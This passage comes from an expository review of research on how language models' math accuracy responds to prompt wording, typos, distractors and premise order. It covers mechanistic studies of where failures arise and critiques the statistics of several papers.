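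Layout could change which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format.

These results are of limited use for mathematics today. The models date from 2023, and the tasks were classification and multiple choice, not problems with worked solutions. For the main results, Sclar and colleagues took whichever possible answer the model gave the highest probability, instead of reading a written answer.

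Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from scoring answers by comparing probabilities or matching text. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the results with those methods, and then again by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

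On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template under the older scoring, which takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The standard deviation was 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and Gemini judged them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.) The comparison changes the task as well as the scoring, but most users see written answers, and accuracy on those varied little between templates.

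Better judging removed a lot of false sensitivity elsewhere, but there was little to remove in mathematics, where the answer checker was already good. For MATH, the older method used algebra software that could recognise two expressions as equal, and its scores varied about as little between templates as the judge's did. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when every template puts the models in the same order, was 0.96 with either method.

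Results are similar on school problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* paraphrased and reformatted the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic, with increasing severity. All four models tested kept at least 80% of their normal accuracy at every level. In scores that give more weight to heavier edits, paraphrasing lowered o4-mini's result by 1.5 points and that of the small Phi-4-mini by 3.8. Reformatting lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 8.1 points but barely changed the other three.

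The wording and layout of the prompt still matter for some weaker models, such as Llama 3 8B in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average score on MATH can stay steady across templates even when individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people grade GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates. On 34 of the questions (68%), the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On the other 16, the template's wording changed whether the model was right.

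That makes the model sound more erratic than it is, because each question had twelve chances to produce a different result. The same data allow an estimate for just two templates. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.786, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all templates agree and about 0 when right and wrong answers fall at random. For right-or-wrong results it can be written as

κ = 1 − D / (2a(1 − a))

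where a is the overall accuracy and D is the average share of questions on which two templates disagree. The term 2a(1 − a) is never more than 0.5, so D is at most 0.214 × 0.5, or about 11%. Half of those disagreements, on average, go from right to wrong when the template changes. The flip rate between two templates is therefore about 5% at most.

A model's average can stay steady even when many of its individual results change. Suppose a test has 500 questions. A model gets the same result on 340 of them whatever the template, and solves each of the other 160 under 80% of templates. If the changes on different questions are independent, the results under two templates will differ on about 51 questions. But the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the model's overall accuracy has a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across templates.

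A tester comparing average accuracy on MATH can therefore use almost any sensible template with a good answer checker. Someone with a single question has more reason to worry about wording, because the answer may depend on it.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, suggest that models use a sentence's structure as a clue to which solution method to apply, so an unfamiliar structure can lead them to the wrong method. They call this syntactic induction.

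In one example, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far if she holds a gemstone. How far outside the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The answer is 3 × 400 − 1,000 = 200 feet. A model answered 1,200, but it got the problem right when the wording was changed to simpler sentences.

The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of school problems. For each problem a model failed, they found a grammatically similar one that it had solved, then had a Llama 3 model rewrite the failed problem to match that one's structure. On GSM8K, the rewrites raised the models' accuracy by between 4.3 points (Qwen) and 11.7 points (Granite).

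These gains don't show that sentence structure caused the failures. Williamson and colleagues retested only the problems that the models had failed, so accuracy could rise but not fall. The models solved between 13% and 32% of the failed GSM8K problems after the rewrites, but they might have solved just as many after another harmless edit. The researchers outlined but didn't run a fairer test, which would involve rewriting every complex problem, whether or not the model had solved it.

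Some of the rewrites also make the problem clearer. One original problem says that Linus buys "a mobile device for $20" and mentions only later that he bought six. The rewrite says from the start that he buys devices for $20 each, which would help a human reader too.

Their evidence also includes higher scores for grammatical complexity on failed problems, which held for all five models on GSM8K. The score is supposed to be independent of length, but one of its three terms is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", that term is 5, while the term for the distance between related words is 0.2. Longer problems therefore score higher, and they often need more steps.

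The claim about choosing the wrong method needs different evidence. A tester could write one type of problem in the sentence structure typical of another and check whether the model uses the other type's method. The dragon mistake doesn't look like a wrong choice of method, because 1,200 is a correct intermediate result and the model only left out the final subtraction.

### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed about 10% of the words in each problem, either by replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two neighbouring characters. In another version, they kept the original words and added fillers such as "um" and "you know". The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. The GPT-5.4 results come from 100 problems and the others from 1,000.

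| Model | Original | Wrong key | Swapped characters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 70.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 | – |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 96 | 87 | 73 | – |

Fillers made almost no difference, so longer text isn't the cause. Typing errors lowered accuracy a lot, and GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning than without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of such errors. The GSM8K results alone leave this uncertain, because with 100 problems, neither gap between reasoning and no reasoning (6 and 9 points) is statistically significant if the runs are treated as independent samples.

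A more basic problem with these results is that a typing error can change the numbers in a problem. Swapping the digits in 48 gives 84, which usually changes the correct answer, but the scoring still uses the old one, so a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. In the four smaller models, 77% of the answers that had been right became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no spell-checker could find such an error, since 84 is a valid number. This scoring might even explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning, if without it the model sometimes gave the answer to the original problem.

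A more controlled test used problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Typing errors in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while errors in an irrelevant passage of the same length lowered it by only 2.5. So typing errors do harm mainly by obscuring information the model needs.

The researchers attribute much of the harm to tokenisation, because a misspelled word breaks into unusual pieces. Errors typical of speech recognition, which replace a word with one that sounds the same, don't break words up this way. They lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy only from 95% to 93%, while swapped characters lowered it to 79%. A separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B complicates the explanation, because swaps at the same 10% rate cut accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the drop of nearly 28 points in the table.

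*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* also tested misspellings and other noise, but discarded any version that changed a quantity or that another language model judged to have lost its meaning. Under its weighted scoring, o4-mini went from 98.0% to 98.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94.3% to 93.5%, while Phi-4-mini fell from 72.3% to 47.2%. Misspellings that don't change the numbers seem to be mainly a problem for small models, though the errors left after filtering may have been fairly easy to read through.

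## What happens inside a model when a harmless change breaks its answer?

Accuracy scores show that an edit broke an answer, but not which part of the work went wrong. Hao and colleagues compared written solutions to their renamed Putnam problems, but such solutions give only indirect evidence. With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the model's internal calculations and alter them.

### How researchers look inside

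A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of layers (80 in Llama 3.3 70B). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a bank of artificial neurons, called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

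A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to guess a fact, such as whether the name "Janet" appeared in the problem, from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. In a balanced yes-or-no test, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Suppose that in one problem someone with 5 apples buys 3, and in another someone with 5 apples eats 3. The answers are 8 and 2. Researchers run the model on both problems, copy a vector from some layer of the "buys" run into the same place in the "eats" run, and let that run continue. If the answer moves from 2 towards 8, the vector carried the operation. The patching effect is

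e = (d_patched − d_eats) / (d_buys − d_eats)

where d is how much higher the model scores 8 than 2. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for 8.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* used pairs like this on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The operation reached the final token's vector at around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. The researchers also took a vector from a problem written in letters, with the solution x − y, and patched it into a problem that called for 5 + 3. This shifted the model's answer from 8 towards 2, so the model had represented subtraction in a form that worked with other numbers and another story.

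The same researchers argue that accuracy drops on altered problems may come from arithmetic errors rather than faulty reasoning. Writing out the steps raised four models' accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 62.8 points, but it improved their ability to set up the right expression in letters by only 6.7 points. Their account fits the evidence from school problems with new numbers, but it explains less about distractors, which leave the required arithmetic unchanged.

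### The duck-egg problem in four stages

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, divided the process more finely, using Llama 3.3 70B and the GSM-Symbolic problems. In their example, from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day?

| Stage | Last layer | What the model has worked out |
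|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | x eggs arrive, y and z get used, the rest sell at u each |
| Operation planning | 36 | (x − y − z) × u |
| Operand binding | 40 | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 |
| Computation | 80 | 18 |

The expressions in the last column are the researchers' interpretation. No probe recovered a formula like (x − y − z) × u from the model.

To find the boundaries, Qu and Gomes took the vector at the position just before the answer and measured how similar it was between problems. At layers 22 and 36, the vectors for different templates became less alike, while those for versions of the same template stayed equally similar, so the model was distinguishing kinds of problem but not yet the numbers in them. At layer 40, the vectors for versions of the same template also became less alike, which suggests that information about their numbers had reached this position.

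Probe results support three of the four boundaries. Probes decoded story-specific words such as "Janet" and "ducks" with an accuracy of 0.78 before layer 22 and 0.53 at that layer, near chance. Accuracy for the numbers in the problem jumped from chance to 0.77 at layer 40, and accuracy for the final answer rose from chance at layer 40 to 0.93 at layer 80.

The loss of name decodability at layer 22 fits the finding that renaming characters barely affects accuracy. Names could still have an influence by affecting which schema the model forms in the first 22 layers. The model also retains the names when it writes out its steps. At the start of such a reply, name decodability fell only to 0.68 and rose again at layer 40, presumably because the model was about to write about Janet.

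A correct plan can take many equivalent forms, so operation planning has no separate probe, and the evidence for it comes from patching. Qu and Gomes paired each problem with a version that needed one more operation, and added a clause that didn't affect the answer to the shorter problem so that the lengths matched. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced all the vectors for the longer question with those for the shorter one. Before layer 22, this had the same effect as asking the shorter question (a patching effect of 1.00). By layer 36 the effect had fallen to 0.21, so the model had already extracted most of the relevant information from the question.

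In a second test, they gave the model the longer problem with a written solution that left out the extra step, then replaced only the solution's last vector with the one from the shorter problem. At layer 30 this hardly changed the model's readiness to give its answer (0.08), but at layer 36 it brought that readiness close to the level for the shorter problem (0.88). When the paired problems differed only in their numbers, the sharp change came at layer 40, where the effect of replacing the question fell from 0.62 to 0.26 in a single layer.

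The similarity measurements and main probes used only problems that Llama solved without writing any steps. It solves 24.1% of the GSM-Symbolic problems that way, compared with 95.0% when it writes steps, so the clearest evidence for the stages comes from the problems that are easiest for it. The change at layer 22 also appeared after written steps, but the arrival of the numbers was less distinct because the model could read them from the steps it had written.

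### Where a distractor does its damage

The original NoOp problems, whose irrelevant clauses cost some models more than half their accuracy, were never released. Qu and Gomes therefore made new ones, choosing by hand from clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed. As a control, they put the same numbers into neutral descriptions and matched the length. A second control had no number at all. These are the accuracy drops, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their steps:

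| Model | Neutral clause without a number | Neutral clause with a number | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra text barely reduced accuracy, and a number the solution didn't need reduced it a little. Most of the drop came from what the added clause seemed to mean. Llama still solved 78.0% of the problems with distractors.

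To find where the failures arose, Qu and Gomes took 346 pairs in which Llama solved the version with the neutral clause and failed the one with the distractor. Replacing the vectors for the failed question with those for the solved one fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer up to layer 22, but by layer 36 the replacement had an effect of only 0.10. The distractor's effect therefore moved from the question into the solution in the same layers as operation planning, before the numbers arrived at layer 40. This is reasonable evidence that the distractor leads the model to plan the wrong operations. However, the pairs came from only 25 templates, so a few kinds of distractor may account for much of the result.

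Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads involved. When a model went wrong, its written solution usually contained a sentence that used the distractor's number. For each head, they measured how much its attention to the distractor raised or lowered the probability of starting that sentence. In layers 23 to 36, they found 163 heads that raised the probability and 134 that lowered it. They then switched these heads off on ordinary problems the model had solved, and doubled their output on distractor problems it had failed.

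| Heads | Solved problems still right with heads off | Failed problems put right by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing against the distractor | 47% | 51% |
| Pushing towards it | 6% | 33% |
| Both groups | 2% | 45% |
| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

Switching the heads off shows that ordinary problem solving depends on them. Two annotators read 60 failures with the identified heads off and 60 with random heads off, without knowing which were which. They agreed that the model had planned the wrong operations in 91% of the first group and 10% of the second. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. With the identified heads off, the model answered 398. With random heads off, it chose the right operations but answered 5,570 instead of 5,572.

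The 51% recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because doubling random heads also corrected 19% of the failures. Many of the failures must therefore have been so close to correct that almost any disturbance could fix them. The random heads also came from outside layers 23 to 36. Random heads from within those layers would have been a better comparison, because they would show whether the identified heads matter more than their neighbours. Doubling the heads that push towards the distractor also helped, which doesn't fit a simple contest between two groups of heads. Qu and Gomes accept this, and point out that their measure covers only one of the things a head does.

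They also tested the doubling only on problems the model had failed. The model failed about 22% of the distractor problems, so recovering 51% of those would add roughly 11 points to overall accuracy. That gain would disappear if doubling also made the model fail about one in seven of the problems it had solved.

The four boundaries reappeared in two smaller models, at layers 11, 27, 32 and 42 of Gemma 2 9B and layers 23, 31, 37 and 48 of Qwen 2.5 14B. The head-scaling result replicated less clearly. Scaling the best group of heads recovered 37% of Gemma's failures, against 22% for random heads, and 26% of Qwen's, against 21%. By the paper's calculation, Llama's advantage over random heads was about four standard errors. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen, which could easily be chance.

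Other edits may interfere with a different stage. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) applied patching to Hindi and Malayalam problems whose text had been reordered. Restoring the tokens that link a person or object to a quantity recovered the most answers, which looks more like a failure to make those links than a failure of planning.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied the calculation itself in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three small Llama models the same arithmetic as symbols, short word problems and Python code, and required an immediate answer. Accuracy varied considerably with the form. Llama 3 8B got 75.4% of the multiplications right in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code.

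Some of the neurons most important for the calculation were the same in all three forms. When the model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses one set of arithmetic neurons for every form, and that failures come from how strongly those neurons are active.

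The overlap is good evidence for shared mechanisms. The corrections are harder to interpret because the correct answer was the same for both runs. The copying took place in layers 16 and above, and a probe could already read the answer from layer 19, so the patch may have copied a finished answer into the failed run without fixing what caused the error.

### Flip rates in *Fragile Reasoning*

Han and colleagues studied the kind of edit that should do the least harm, pairing 677 GSM8K problems with altered versions. Of these versions, 341 had new names and 336 had a new number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". The table shows the flip rates and, for the 60 failures they examined in each model, the number that activation patching corrected.

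| Model | All | Names | Number format | Put right by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

These rates are very high, and the highest, 63.1% for Mistral, is hard to believe. A model can only flip on a problem it has solved, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. Han and colleagues don't report how many it solved. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports 42.8% for the same model on GSM8K, though with strict answer-format rules. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 39.7% for version 0.1 and 56.2% for version 0.3.

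The rates must be shares of all 677 pairs, because the repair experiments list 305 flipped problems for Mistral, which is 45.1% of 677. If they were shares of only the solved problems, the difficulty would disappear. Perhaps the selected problems were easier than average, or the prompt suited the model better. But even if Mistral solved 70% of the originals, it would have failed nine in ten of those once "$5" became "5 dollars".

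A fault in the scoring seems at least as likely. For example, a model that has just read "5 dollars" might answer "18 dollars", and a strict checker expecting "18" would reject it. This is a guess, but reading a sample of the flipped answers would quickly show whether it is right.

The rates for the other two models are possible but high. Llama 3 8B solved 75.2% of GSM8K in *A Careful Examination*. At that accuracy, a flip rate of 43.8% would mean that changing the number format made the model fail well over half the problems it could otherwise solve.

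Han and colleagues also don't report how many answers changed from wrong to right, so we can't calculate the drop in accuracy. This matters most for names, because Xu and colleagues found that new names caused almost no average loss. Flip rates of 18 to 27% could be compatible with that finding only if changes from wrong to right cancelled nearly all the changes from right to wrong.

### Three kinds of failure?

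Han and colleagues use the patching results to distinguish three kinds of failure. They call Llama's failures localized because restoring the original vectors at a single layer often fixed them. They call Mistral's failures distributed and Qwen's entangled because patching rarely or never fixed them.

Poor recovery may partly reflect the method. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) patched every layer at once after typing errors and similar noise, which should undo the damage completely. This recovered 90% of failures in Llama 3 8B, but only 67% in Qwen 2.5 7B and at most 65% in Mistral 7B v0.3. They treated results from any model below 80% as exploratory. A ceiling of 67% can't by itself explain zero recoveries out of 60, but it is a reason not to assume that the contrast between the models reflects how they reason.

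The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" is even weaker. It depends on whether switching off the attention or the MLP in one layer fixes more failures. In Mistral, switching off attention fixed 27 of 60 failures and switching off the MLP fixed 21. In Qwen, attention fixed 24 and the MLP 29. Differences of five or six problems could be due to chance.

Oddly, too, removing part of Qwen rescued nearly half the failures, while restoring the original vectors rescued none. A failure counted as rescued if the removal worked at any one of 28 layers, so each problem had many chances. Like the recoveries from doubling random heads, this suggests that the model came close to answering many of the failed problems correctly.

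Han and colleagues also used the logit lens, which shows the token each layer would predict if it were the last. On flipped problems, the predictions for the original and altered versions began to differ about two layers earlier than on stable ones (at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 in Mistral, for example). But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of flipping from the effect of the type of change, because changes of number format caused more flips than changes of name and may also alter the early layers more.

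### Attempts at repair

Han and colleagues tried to repair the failures mainly by retraining a few layers or by adding a steering vector, which is the average difference between the model's vectors for original and altered problems. Steering recovered 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's, and retraining did about as well. The researchers take the order of the three models as support for their division of the failures into three kinds.

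The paper didn't test a random correction for comparison. In Qu and Gomes's experiments, doubling random heads recovered 19 to 22% of failures. Those were other models and other failures, but the results show that a 12% recovery rate could easily arise without any real repair. The paper also doesn't report how many solved problems the corrections broke. For a third method, which edited Qwen's weights directly, it lists a recovery of −2 out of 180, although a count of failures that became correct can't be negative.

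Labiosa and colleagues trained small add-on modules, called adapters, at different depths to correct for noise. In Llama 3 8B, adapters in layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy on noisy problems by 2.5 points, and those in layers 5 to 9 lowered it by 6.4. Patching had suggested that restoring the original vectors helped most in the early layers. Han and colleagues retrained layers 3 to 5 of the same model and reported an 11.3% recovery.

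The likely reason is that patching supplies exactly the right vector for one problem, while an adapter changes how the model processes every problem, and a change in an early layer affects all the later ones. Only adapters near the end of Llama helped, by 1.1 points at best. In another model, Phi-3.5, an adapter produced a loss of 3.5 points when answers were limited to 512 tokens. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a gain of 7.3 points with the same adapter, but it had cut answers off at 100 tokens and scored the unfinished ones as empty.

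### Do these models only match patterns?

The patching experiments are good evidence that these models do more than match a problem's wording to wording they have seen before, at least on school problems. If they only matched wording, we would not expect information about the names to fade from their internal state before the operations are determined, or a representation of subtraction copied from a problem in letters to work in a problem about something else.

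A model could still pass through orderly stages while choosing its operations from superficial cues, which is roughly what Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from the NoOp problems. Qu and Gomes show where the model makes this mistake, but not that it plans by a sounder method when it gets the answer right.

It is similarly unclear whether the model's arithmetic counts as reasoning. Many of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied respond to a particular pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Together these neurons produce correct sums, but not by the column addition that children learn. Whether this is reasoning depends on whether reasoning requires a general procedure or only reliable results.

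All of these findings come from open-weight models much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and the models in *Fragile Reasoning* have 7 or 8 billion. None is a reasoning model. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering has many chances to correct a mistake, so a bad plan at layer 36 need not decide its answer. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the leading proprietary models, because patching requires access to their internal states.

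## Do models order equations and proofs the way mathematicians do?

Swapping the sides of an equation never changes its truth, but mathematicians have habits about which side comes first. For example, they usually write the distributive law as x(y + z) = xy + xz rather than xy + xz = x(y + z). Boguraev and colleagues argue that such habits carry information for the reader, and they ran two experiments to see whether language models have learned them. One tested how GPT-4o turns equations into stories and back. The other measured which order of steps four smaller models predict in rules and proofs.

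### What mathematicians notice

The rules and proofs came from a 2022 article by Alison Mirin and Paul Dawkins, who used breaching experiments, in which researchers break a suspected social rule without announcing it and watch how people react. *Sameness of Representation of Mathematical Entities* (Mirin, 2021) describes interviews of this kind with the same examples. Nine people who had graduate degrees in mathematics and had taught it at a university read short texts aloud and explained them. They knew only that the study was about how experts read, write and interpret mathematics. Most of the texts reversed the usual order, and one proof had its steps jumbled.

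| Text | Readers who objected to the order |
|---|---|
| Proof about identity elements (jumbled) | 8 of 8 |
| Difference quotient of x² | 8 of 9 |
| Step of a proof by induction | 7 of 8 |
| Product rule for derivatives | 6 of 9 |
| Laws of exponents | 2 of 3 |
| Distributive law | 3 of 7 |
| Definition of a homomorphism | 2 of 9 |
| Proof in set theory | 0 of 4 |

Readers often complained that something had come out of nowhere. The reversed difference quotient starts with 2x + h, which is normally the result, and one reader responded, "Who is this? I don't know her". Readers also wanted the topic on the left and the explanation on the right. In the product rule, (fg)′ is what we want to find and fg′ + f′g is how to find it, so (fg)′ goes first.

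The ordering habits seem strong for chains of several steps and weaker for single equations. The counts probably understate these habits, because some readers noticed an odd order but didn't mention it until later. Three of the four readers of the set theory proof were also unfamiliar with the field.

### Equations turned into stories

To test GPT-4o, Boguraev and colleagues generated random equations with two terms on each side, such as 4 + 3x = 9x − 2, and paired each with its reverse. They asked GPT-4o to act as a middle-school teacher and write a word problem for each equation. In a separate prompt, they gave GPT-4o the word problem and asked for the equation behind it.

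Slightly shortened, the two stories that Boguraev and colleagues print for that equation are:

- **4 + 3x = 9x − 2:** Sally has 4 candies and gets 3 more for every sticker she has. Jimmy has 9 candies per sticker but loses 2. They end up with equal numbers of candies. How many stickers does each have?
- **9x − 2 = 4 + 3x:** Alex has nine equal packs of cards. He gives away 2 cards and now has 4 more than three packs. How many cards are in a pack?

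Across five sets of 200 pairs, GPT-4o recovered the equation in the order that had produced the story 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 51 to 54%). It returned the reversed equation 0.2% of the time.

The other 48% or so matched neither. Some of these may be harmless rearrangements, such as 3x + 4 for 4 + 3x. Others may come from equations that are hard to turn into a sensible story. One of the paper's own examples, 2x + 3 = 4 − 5x, has the solution x = 1/7, which makes no sense if x is a number of stickers.

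The researchers conclude that GPT-4o, like people, doesn't treat the equals sign as purely symmetrical. A simpler explanation is that the model writes about the left side first and later copies the quantities in the order the story mentions them. Sally's candies come before Jimmy's, so 4 + 3x comes before 9x − 2. A short program that translated one sentence at a time would produce the same result without representing what the order conveys.

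The story about Alex offers slightly more evidence because it has a direction. Giving away two cards leads to what he has now, whereas Sally and Jimmy are interchangeable. Some of Mirin's mathematicians read equations in a similar way, as an operation followed by its result. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting Jimmy before Sally and checking whether the recovered equation flips. If it did, order of mention would be enough to explain the result for stories like Sally and Jimmy's.

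Both equations have the solution x = 1, and a model that solves either story correctly will get that answer, so this experiment does not show brittleness.

### How expected is each order?

The experiment on rules and proofs used surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text. For a text of N tokens, the average per-token surprisal is

S = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

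where p is the probability the model gives to token wᵢ after reading everything before it. With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Surprisal also predicts how hard people find a text to process, as *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) notes.

Take a chain of three equal expressions:

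- A: (x + 1)² − x²
- B: (x² + 2x + 1) − x²
- C: 2x + 1

They can stand in six orders, and all six chains are true. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that each expression is a single token and that a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Order | Probability of each expression in turn | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A = B = C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.00 |
| A = C = B | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.00 |
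| B = C = A | 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 | (3 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2.33 |
| C = B = A | 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 | (3 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2.33 |
| B = A = C | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 | (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.67 |
| C = A = B | 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 | (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.67 |

This model prefers the natural order, which expands the expression and then simplifies it.

Boguraev and colleagues did the same with every possible order of ten real examples, each preceded by a short introduction. They used two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and two trained for mathematics, Mathstral 7B and Qwen2-Math 7B. In nine of the ten examples, the natural order had among the lowest surprisals. In seven of those, it had the lowest surprisal in every model. In the other two, the difference quotient and the proof about identity elements, a few similar orders had lower surprisal. Training for mathematics made no significant difference (p = 0.548).

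Six of the ten examples are single equations with only two possible orders, so a model with no preference would pick the natural one half the time. The longer chains are much better evidence. The proof about identity elements has five expressions and therefore 120 possible orders. The natural order was at the 98.3rd percentile, so about two orders ranked above it. The difference quotient has six expressions and 720 possible orders, and about three ranked above the natural one.

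The exception was the product rule. The researchers suggest that the cause is its unusual notation, which has f and g where mathematicians expect f(x) and g(x), and they report a consistent preference once they changed this. But if the experiment used the equations as printed, the exception may simply be a labelling mistake. Their appendix lists fg′ + f′g = (fg)′ as the natural form, which is the backwards version that Mirin's readers objected to. A reworded version has the rule the usual way round, still with plain f and g, and the models clearly preferred that order.

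### Could the models be reciting?

These are textbook formulas, so a model might prefer the natural order only because it has memorised the passage. To test this, the researchers made three more versions of each example. One reworded the text, mostly in the introduction, another replaced the variables and some names of rules with emojis, and the third did both. The preferences mostly remained, although the rewording removed the clear preference for one law of exponents.

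The emojis are a good control for memorised strings, because few textbooks use them in formulas. They preserve a formula's familiar shape, though. An emoji version of the distributive law still has a bracket on one side and a sum of two products on the other, and the law is still named in the introduction. So the models have learned something more general than particular passages, but they may have learned only how particular rules are usually laid out.

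The introductions also hint at the order. The introduction to the set theory proof includes the statement ⋃(a⁺) = a, and the natural chain then starts with ⋃(a⁺) and ends with a. A model that tends to repeat recent text would favour this order. Some mathematicians Mirin interviewed gave a similar reason, wanting a proof to start with whatever the previous sentence had ended on. Repetition may therefore be part of how the convention works, which makes it hard to tell a model that has learned the convention from one that only repeats recent text.

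Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is to a model, not whether the text is correct. The models did not have to check a proof or solve a problem, and a model could assign high surprisal to a backwards proof and still follow it perfectly. The agreement with mathematicians is also weaker than it appears. All four models assigned lower surprisal to the usual order in the set theory proof, where none of the four readers objected to the reversed order, and in the homomorphism example, where two of nine did. However, surprisal can register a preference too slight for a person to mention.

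Both experiments used models from 2024, and the proof experiment used small ones. Larger models would probably show the same preferences because they predict text better, but these results can't establish that.

### Premises out of order

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether the order of premises affects models' accuracy. Their logic problems list facts about Alice and rules with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and ask for a proof that Alice has some property. The forward order lists the rules in the order the proof uses them. The researchers compared other orders with this one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of rules in the same order as in the proof minus the share in the opposite order. τ is 1 for the forward order, −1 for the exact reverse and about 0 for a thorough shuffle.

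The table shows the percentage of problems with a fully valid proof when the proof needed twelve rules and the problem contained no others.

| Model | Forward (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reverse (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

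Every model did best with the forward order, and the drops are far too large to be chance. The models tended to apply the rules in the order they read them. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often invented a fact that made it apply. Adding irrelevant rules made the effect larger, but the position of the useful rules hardly mattered. With eight useful rules and ten irrelevant ones, PaLM 2-L solved 67 to 68% of the forward problems and 39 to 40% of the reversed ones, whether the useful rules came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the prompt.

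It is less clear whether this is brittleness in the strict sense. Shuffling the list leaves the logic and the answer the same, but forces the solver to search for the next rule at every step. Chen and colleagues expect shuffling to make the problems harder for people.

They also reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems, a set they call R-GSM. The counts of lost and gained answers below follow from the accuracies they report.

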